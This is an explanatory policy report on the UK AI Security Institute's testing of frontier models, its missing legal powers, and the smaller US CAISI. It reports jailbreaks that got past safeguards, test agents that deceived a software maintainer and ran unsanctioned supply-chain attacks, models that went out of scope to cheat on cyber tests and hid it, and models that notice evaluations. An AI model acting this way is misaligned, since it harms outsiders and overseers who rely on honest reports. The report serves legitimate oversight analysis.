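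The testers compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

| Test | Testers | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine learning model | US | 57% | 48% |
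| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

The third row is an average on a scale from no improvement (0) to the best that humans had achieved (100), and the others are success rates. Some of the differences are too small to mean anything. In the first row, 32.5 and 35 per cent are 13 and 14 challenges out of 40, and the standard error of each score is between seven and eight percentage points. The new model did better than its competitors in the British cyber result, but that result covers only the apprentice-level part of a set of 47 challenges, so a few tasks could account for that gap too. Together, the two results suggest that the new model was about as good at hacking as its competitors. A minister with only one institute's figures might have heard that it was slightly worse or noticeably better, depending on the institute.

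The American testers used LAB-Bench, a public set of nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. The model scored well below human experts in most categories. When the testers gave it software for working with DNA and protein sequences, it did better than the experts on questions about those sequences. The Institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings, so the public can't judge what the Institute's access to secret knowledge added.

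The US institute tested the safeguards with published jailbreaks, most of which worked. The UK institute used published jailbreaks and some of its own, and found that it could routinely get around the safeguards.

The report lists several limits of the tests. The testers had tuned their agent software to the Claude models, so the comparison with OpenAI's was not quite fair. They spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, and a bigger budget might have produced better scores. Users would have months to find tricks the testers missed. The two institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was or wasn't safe to release.

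Anthropic received the findings before the release. NIST's account doesn't mention any changes the company made in response, although both institutes had just broken its safeguards. This was perhaps not surprising at the time, since every leading model had the same weakness.

The AI Security Institute published the results of its joint test of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December 2024. The test covered cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. o1 was one of the first models to reason at length before answering. In the American test, it solved 18 of the same 40 public cyber challenges (45 per cent), while the best comparison model solved 14. Those 18 included every challenge that any of the other models had solved, plus three on cryptography that none of them had. This is better evidence of progress than the percentages alone, because all the models faced the same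 tasks. The testers again had limited time and called their findings preliminary.

By the end of 2024, 13 months after Bletchley, the Institute had publicly confirmed testing three models before release: o1 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These came from two companies, while the Bletchley text had listed ten names. The Institute had done more testing in private, but outsiders don't know how much.

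### Should testing be compulsory?

The main criticism of this arrangement is that a company can end it at any time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and gives the Institute the lowest rating, "failing", for its power to correct or stop a dangerous system. The Institute cannot demand information, require changes to a model or block a release. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, but these points about the Institute's powers are matters of fact.

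For most of its existence, the Institute could say that being denied access to a model was a theoretical problem. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the Institute test it first, although it gave access to similar American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on the Financial Times, this had never happened with an Anthropic model before, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the Institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week.

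Later in the month, however, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the Institute might lose access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By 12 October the Institute was testing American models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

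The interruption was short, but it supports the critics. Access that had taken three years to build up disappeared within weeks, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the Institute's work. The usual remedy, a British law making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, would work best on a reluctant company that needs British customers, and much less well on a foreign government. Such a law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because only selected American organisations could use it. And if the US government forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to choose which government to disobey. It would probably obey its own, and release the model late in Britain or not at all.

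Supporters of the voluntary system argue that it produces deeper access than a law would, and they can cite collaborations after 2024. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published by Anthropic, says that both institutes tested several versions of the company's system for blocking jailbreaks before it was deployed with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds that government researchers received models at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to customers, and internal security information. Their findings led to changes in Anthropic's defences. OpenAI reported a similar collaboration, and *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker) notes that the Institute itself described developers as providing deep system access.

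A statute probably couldn't require all of this. A law has to set a minimum that courts can enforce, such as access to the finished model for 15 working days, and a company's lawyers would then advise it to provide nothing more. Engineers would also have less reason to point testers towards weaknesses if they expected a penalty for each one. Europe's experience suggests that rules can also be as vague as promises. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what this means in practice, so Charnock and colleagues had to propose definitions.

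Still, deep cooperation without a law doesn't show that a law would have prevented it. Manufacturers talk to staff at the US Food and Drug Administration even though it can recall a medical device and Rost rates it as strong on both accountability and the power to correct mistakes. A legal minimum, with voluntary access on top, would protect the Institute if a single company refused access and leave room for the kind of work Anthropic describes. Some companies might then give only the minimum. For a country that makes few of the models itself, that seems a smaller risk than having no minimum, though it depends on how badly companies want to sell in Britain.

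Even a right to test would not guarantee that testers find everything a model can do. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, which might let them hide an ability.

### Plans for a British statute

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the government committed only to “seek to establish” such legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and make the Institute an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. But the government didn't bring the bill forward, and Rost found in 2026 that Parliament had still not passed any such law.

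The incidents of summer 2026 revived the subject. On 12 October the minister for AI promised that the government would “legislate wherever necessary” (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. This is useful but a long way from compulsory testing, because companies report incidents after they have happened. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said even the reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident, such as a hospital or a power company.

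*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Later that month, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) said the Institute was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. It has reason to be careful, because in the meantime it relies on the companies that a law would bind for access to their models.

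On 30 November, Burnham put more weight on an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept. One would let independent experts check how developers manage the risks, which comes close to a right to test. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation, which they remain free to decline.

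## What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found and changed

By the end of 2025 the Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, but the public had seen few of the results. The Institute had mostly shared them within government and with the AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published combined results from its first two years. During 2026 it more often published findings about named models, and most of these findings were about hacking.

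### Two years of results in one report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. For chemistry and biology, the Institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent professional experience, such as four years of work on biosecurity policy, scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology.

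The Institute made the questions hard on purpose, because a test on which experts scored 95 per cent would have left little room to measure how much better a model was. But a team of specialists who each answered only the questions in their own field would probably have scored well above the human baseline of 38 per cent, because a PhD covers a narrow field and a virologist may know little about plant genetics.

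Most of the science results are given relative to these baselines, so they are easy to mistake for absolute scores. In biology, where experts scored 38 per cent, the best models did up to 60 per cent better, which means a score of about 61 per cent. In 2022 models had scored 40 per cent below the experts, or about 23 per cent. The lead was larger on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong. Experts scored 44 per cent on these in biology, and the best models scored almost 90 per cent more, or roughly 83 per cent.

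One study tested whether this knowledge helps amateurs by having people without expertise write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (presumably a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities. If, for illustration, 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the result would mean that about 54 per cent of the model group did, with a range of 41 to 66 per cent.

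That is a large effect, but it was measured on a written plan. The Institute scores the instructions that models write themselves on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks an essential component. Other language models do the marking, and staff have checked only selected instructions in a real laboratory. In the Institute's internal studies, novices with a model also succeeded at difficult laboratory work, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The Institute gave no success rates, and the link between use and success may just mean that persistent people ask more questions.

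Progress in the other areas was just as quick:

| Test | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | under 9% | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | under 5% | over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% | over 60% |

Self-replication here means a model copies itself to other computers. The score comes from 11 of the 20 tasks in the Institute's set. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and much worse at installing a copy and keeping it running. The Institute also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming, and found none. The search relied on what the models wrote while they worked, so it would have missed a model that kept a plan to underperform out of its written reasoning.

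The Institute's researchers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. An expert took ten minutes to break one system and over seven hours to break another released six months later. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a 40-fold improvement “between model generations”. That overstates the progress, because the figure compares two systems on one subject, biological misuse, which developers defend most heavily. Simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. More capable models also did not tend to have better safeguards. In data from a public competition, capability explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

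A figure such as seven hours of expert work is also an unreliable measure of security, because it matters less if a program can do the work instead. In February 2026, two months after the report, the Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The findings on AI's effects on society were less alarming. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. In an experiment on political questions, people who asked a chatbot ended up about as well informed as those who searched the internet.

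The report doesn't name the models behind its charts, so readers can see that the best score rose but can't tell which developer's model behaved carelessly. The scores are more likely to be too low than too high, because AISI often couldn't fine-tune the models and didn't always adapt its agent software to each one. When its engineers spent two weeks improving that software for one model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

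### An attack in 32 steps

The Trends Report found that models on a cyber range rarely got past the first of nine hidden texts. Four months later, a model completed a range from start to finish.

The Institute calls this range The Last Ones. It imitates a company's network, and the full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. The Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. It then works alone until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens. At an illustrative price of £4 per million tokens, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost £400.

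Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

The Institute then received a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that it had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed the Institute's second range, Cooling Tower, three times out of ten. That range imitates an industrial site, and the April version had got stuck in its ordinary office systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. (An earlier count, in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks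 among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, was two of ten.)

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not to measure how often it succeeds. If two versions of a model each had a 45 per cent chance of finishing an attempt, their totals over ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The rise from three to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that the older one could not, which supports the conclusion that it improved.

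The newer checkpoint's result is perhaps the more important finding for a government. A model can improve noticeably under the same name, so a single test before release may cover a version that the developer soon replaces.

The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and AISI adds that the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. A real intruder who sets off alarms may lose access after the third step. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

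The Institute also measures progress with a larger set of short, separate tasks. For each model it estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

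It is impossible to tell by how much they beat them, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The Institute has human completion times for just over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' guesses for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the allowance on the range, to keep new results comparable with old ones. Even with that limit, the test had become too easy for the best models.

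### Test agents that acted against real people

The July 2026 test in which agents acted against real people and organisations compared an old range with a new one. The Institute used seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking. Both choices were common in the field. On 28 July its security staff noticed suspicious traffic leaving a test machine. According to the Institute's *Incident Report*, the agents had taken 19 actions against outsiders, in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to win approval for it, but the human maintainer refused.

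The Institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of finding this. It found no resulting harm. But the actions had begun on 25 July, so nobody noticed them for up to three days. The Institute made the incident public on 4 August, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These rates are a poor guide to how either model would behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used things an earlier one had left online, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

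OpenAI described a prompt that told the agents which networks were in scope and named several systems that were out of bounds. However, the Institute had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet connection, because it had not been clear that such models needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. This explains part of the behaviour, but other agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed to solve the task within them.

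The Institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. Its main error was not revisiting this judgement quickly enough as models improved, a delay it admitted. A testing body can easily repeat this mistake, because a set-up that has worked safely 20 times seems proven, even though each new model brings a new risk. It would be safer to base the limits on what the next model might do and to review them before each new model arrives.

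AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building narrower network controls into its ranges. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Its general security monitoring had caught the July traffic only afterwards. Another government would do well to include all of this in its first budget. It would also need somebody with authority to stop a test at night or on a weekend, since 25 July was a Saturday.

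### What the Institute found in GPT-6 Astra

The Institute next tested for similar behaviour in an environment where the people and the internet were simulated. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the Institute ran the model there with its cyber classifiers off to see whether it would attack software without permission. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

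Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. The reply was arguably ambiguous, and a human contractor might also have read it as a yes. However, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on outside targets after the Institute rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

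A more serious doubt is whether Astra knew that its environment was simulated. An agent that notices this may see no harm in attacking imaginary people, or it may behave unusually well because it suspects a test. The Institute called this the main limitation of its results. It thought the model might attempt the same attacks outside a simulation, given the test records and the earlier incidents. OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block such attacks, so customers would not use the model in the state in which it was tested.

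OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be true, because the tests were different and a model can respect limits in one setting and ignore them in another. This is probably the best example of what an outside tester adds, because a government with only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the new model was safer.

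### A harder range, solved at the first attempt

After April the Institute built ranges with real defences. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with protected administrator accounts, encrypted internal traffic and automatic defensive software. Unlike in The Last Ones, the builders did not plant a route to the target. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the Institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

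On 1 December it announced that two had. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
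| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The numbers are small, but these results are much less likely to be due to luck than three out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would solve all 12 in a set of 12 runs only about one time in 20. The Institute also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, none of which its earlier ranges had brought out.

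However, a configuration error in the range let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The Institute had meant them to break in from outside. The runs therefore show what the models could do from inside the network, but provide little evidence of whether they could have got there. The Institute did not catch the error in its own review, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The error remained after five months of work on the range, so a new testing body should expect to make some mistakes too.

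The range was also easier than a good corporate network in some respects. No security team watched it, one of Windows' protections was off for technical reasons, and its software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. It had no cloud services, which most companies now use, and no real employees. The models also ran without their developers' safeguards. But in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the Institute called its findings “a floor, not a ceiling”, since better agent software, a bigger budget or a human helper could all improve a model's performance.

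The Institute had learned from July. It ran these tests without internet access and separately monitored what the models did, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. An offline test may underestimate the danger, because a real attacker could look things up and download tools, but after July that drawback seems worth accepting.

The range took five months to build, and the best models passed it the first time they were tested on it. Testers can still use it to compare models by time and cost and to see when a weaker model catches up, but it can no longer measure how much better the next leading model is. A testing body therefore has to start building its next range before it has used the current one, which requires a permanent team.

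### Which results are public

The table lists the main models about which the Institute published findings from November 2025 to early December 2026. The dates are publication dates.

| Model | Published | Tested before release? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Opus 4.5 yes, others unclear | tests of whether the models act against people's intentions |
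| Claude Mythos Preview | April and May 2026 | yes | finished the 32-step attack in 3, later 6, of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | unclear | finished the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | no | about as good at hacking as closed models 4 to 7 months older |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | unclear | behind the leading American closed models at hacking (joint test with CAISI) |
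| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | special versions, not on sale | unsanctioned actions in ten runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | September and December 2026 | yes for the September findings | unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs; solved Zero Energy |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | yes, on 10–13 November | solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs |

The published tests are a small part of the work. In December 2025 the Institute reported that it had tested more than 30 systems, but by then it had named only five in the titles and summaries of blog posts about tests, judging by its list of posts. In October 2026 the minister for AI mentioned that the Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but two weeks later the list had nothing on that model. By then, the Institute had published no post in 2026 announcing what a named general-purpose model could do in biology or chemistry, although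 it had called these areas a priority since 2023.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A would-be attacker could learn from a detailed biology result which model to use and what to ask it, and a jailbreak should stay private at least until the developer has fixed it. These reasons don't apply to a list of the models tested, the dates and the number of days allowed for each test. But publishing that list would show which companies cooperate, and the Institute may be reluctant to do that while it depends on their consent.

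Published results can mislead too. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating in cyber tests had tried to cheat, meaning that it had gone out of scope to complete the task. The models often didn't mention this in their reasoning and didn't reliably disclose it when asked. If a model reaches the target through a fault in the test, its score overstates its skill. Limited budgets and basic agent software lower scores, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

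### What the tests changed

In the government's press release on the Trends Report, the minister for AI said the Institute works with developers to “find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used”. How much of this can outsiders confirm?

Some repairs are on record, including those that Anthropic made to its defences. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also says that the company's work with the two governments led to real security improvements. It mentions joint attacks on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and says that the weaknesses found were quickly fixed. However, its most detailed example concerns the American body, CAISI, whose staff found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They had received early access but attacked the version already on sale, so this example doesn't support the minister's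 “before”.

The companies are also describing a partnership that makes them look responsible. Better evidence would be published results showing that an attack worked before a repair and failed after it. The jump from ten minutes to seven hours doesn't show this, because it compares different systems. AISI attributed the progress to extra layers of defence that several companies had added and to faster repair of jailbreaks. The Institute presumably helped speed up the repairs, but outsiders can't tell how much.

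The effect of the Institute's testing on what companies disclose is easier to see. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks. Socket pointed out that the system card described the simulated attacks on software maintainers, which the launch announcement left out. A careful customer could therefore read an unfavourable outside finding on the first day, 25 days before the Institute published its post. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in all settings. The change fits what the Institute had found, but nothing links it to the Institute.

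The finding did not stop the launch. GPT-6.2 Astra had a similar history. The Institute tested it from 10 to 13 November and OpenAI released it in the middle of the month, which left at most a few days to act on the result. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied to the December findings that it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the tested version had, and that wider access required further security checks. But OpenAI had already placed both Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk. The Institute's test confirmed that decision and gave outsiders a reason to believe it, but did not cause it.

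The clearest result inside government is the advice the National Cyber Security Centre issued alongside the Zero Energy findings. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. He advised them to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours instead of days. He admitted that only the urgency of this advice was new. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he cautioned that the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

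Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027, and the Institute's July comparison points to a similar date. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, one that matches GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. The Institute warned against using the gap to predict dates, because open models might not repeat the sudden jumps that closed ones made in spring 2026. Still, the comparison gives defenders a rough date after which developers' safeguards will no longer help much, because anyone who downloads a model can remove them.

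The Zero Energy results also reached Burnham before he called for an international agreement on 30 November. He may have wanted one anyway, given the summer's incidents and the directors' letter, so the policy can't be attributed to the test. But the test gave him a recent result from his own officials, on a model that had been on sale for about two weeks.

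## The smaller American institute founded at the same time

The British and American governments announced their institutes in the same week of November 2023 and gave them much the same job. Both test the most capable models by agreement with the developers, and neither can stop a release. They have worked together, most visibly on the joint tests of 2024. But CAISI, the American institute, has had far less money, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the British funding has bought.

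### Three names in three years

CAISI began under President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's AI directives in his first week back in office, as Investing News Network reported, but kept the institute. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the institute's main role hardly changed. NIST still lists evaluations and voluntary agreements among the institute's tasks. It also lists two that reflect the administration's priorities: looking for backdoors in rival countries' models and opposing foreign regulation that burdens American technology.

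CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the post for four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising where he had worked. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over in April and resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also been CAISI's acting director.

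In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. In November, two former officials said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

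The British and American testing institutes both moved closer to the head of government in 2026. Britain announced its move in a public fact sheet, while anonymous officials revealed the American one. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought CAISI would gain prominence and perhaps funding.

CAISI's place among other AI bodies is also unsettled. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, so they would be due by about early February 2027. Meanwhile, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported in December that leading AI companies had promised, under a voluntary accord with the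 White House, to arrange their own checks by setting up internal teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of the year. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked in the Associated Press story what role that leaves for government testing.

CAISI also has no law establishing it, so an administration can reorganise it largely at will. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill to change this in June 2026, but Congress has not yet passed such a law.

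### Ten million dollars a year

Congress funds CAISI through NIST, and the amount appears in the explanatory statement that accompanies the spending act. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement for fiscal year 2026, which runs from October 2025 to September 2026. It provides “no less than” $55 million for NIST's research on AI and its measurement, and “up to” $10 million for CAISI. The first amount is a minimum and the second a maximum, so NIST could spend $6 million on CAISI and still follow the statement. (The act gives the statement the usual effect on how agencies allocate the money, according to the Congressional Record (2026).)

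CAISI received the full $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The three-year total was $30 million, or about £22 million at $1.34 to the pound, which is less than DSIT spent on the two-day summit at Bletchley Park.

The table converts the UK Institute's budgets at the same rate.

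| UK Institute's annual budget | In dollars | Multiple of CAISI's $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| £60m (2026–27, before any extra money) | $80m | 8.0 |
| £66m (first allocation for 2025–26) | $88m | 8.8 |
| £69m (later budget for 2025–26) | $92m | 9.2 |
| £100m (if the extra £120m covers three years) | $134m | 13.4 |

The exchange rate matters less than the choice of year. At $1.25 to the pound, £66 million would be 8.3 times CAISI's budget, and at $1.40 it would be 9.2 times. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which fits the £60 million figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts it at roughly one-tenth. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the UK Institute almost six times CAISI's funding, which would be right only if CAISI had about $14–15 million. Transformer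 may have counted money from other sources or made a mistake.

Both budgets leave out a lot. The British one excludes the public supercomputers and the time of intelligence officials. The $10 million excludes most of NIST's other work on AI, including grants such as the $6 million it awarded to Carnegie Mellon University in 2024 for a centre on testing AI. It also excludes whatever the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies spend on testing models. The British budget would be only 1.6 times as large if all of NIST's $55 million counted, but much of NIST's AI research has little to do with frontier models, such as a recent project that finds safe evacuation routes on a building's floor plan.

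CAISI's funding is also less certain from year to year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) showed that NIST's spending plan for fiscal 2026 was still under review in the executive branch on 27 March, almost halfway through that fiscal year. For fiscal 2027, the House's spending bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, a cut of $119 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Because CAISI depends on such decisions, it can hardly promise a recruit a job for three years or sign a long contract for computing.

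### Staff, computing and partners

CAISI's headcount is harder to establish than its budget. Transformer wrote that the UK Institute had more than three times CAISI's staff. If that refers to technical staff, and the UK Institute had a little over 100, CAISI would have about 30. Its budget would then be $333,000 per person, compared with up to $880,000 at the UK Institute.

An American tester would cost much less partly because the British budget also pays for grants, contractors and custom-built cyber ranges. Another budget may also cover some of the people working for CAISI, for instance those lent by a different agency. If each of 30 employees cost $250,000 a year, including benefits, their pay would come to $7.5 million, leaving $2.5 million for computing, outside experts and everything else.

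The size of CAISI's staff seems to be more of a problem than its quality. Transformer reports that many people consider the technical staff among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, sat on the British Taskforce's advisory board in 2023.

CAISI uses cloud servers, on which it can run open-weight models itself. It reaches closed models over the internet, as the UK Institute usually does. Its partners include the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the intelligence agencies. NIST also lists an agreement to support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies might buy, made with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. It lists one with OpenMined too, which was already a partner of the British Taskforce.

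In July 2026 the developers working with CAISI included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The terms of their agreements are less clear. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Testing continued afterwards, so the agreements probably remained in place.

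### An evaluation of a Chinese model

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test the model because its weights were open.

The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), compares the model with several others on nine sets of tasks. The table shows the scores, in per cent, for six of those sets.

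| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking flaws in a browser's code | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing bugs in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
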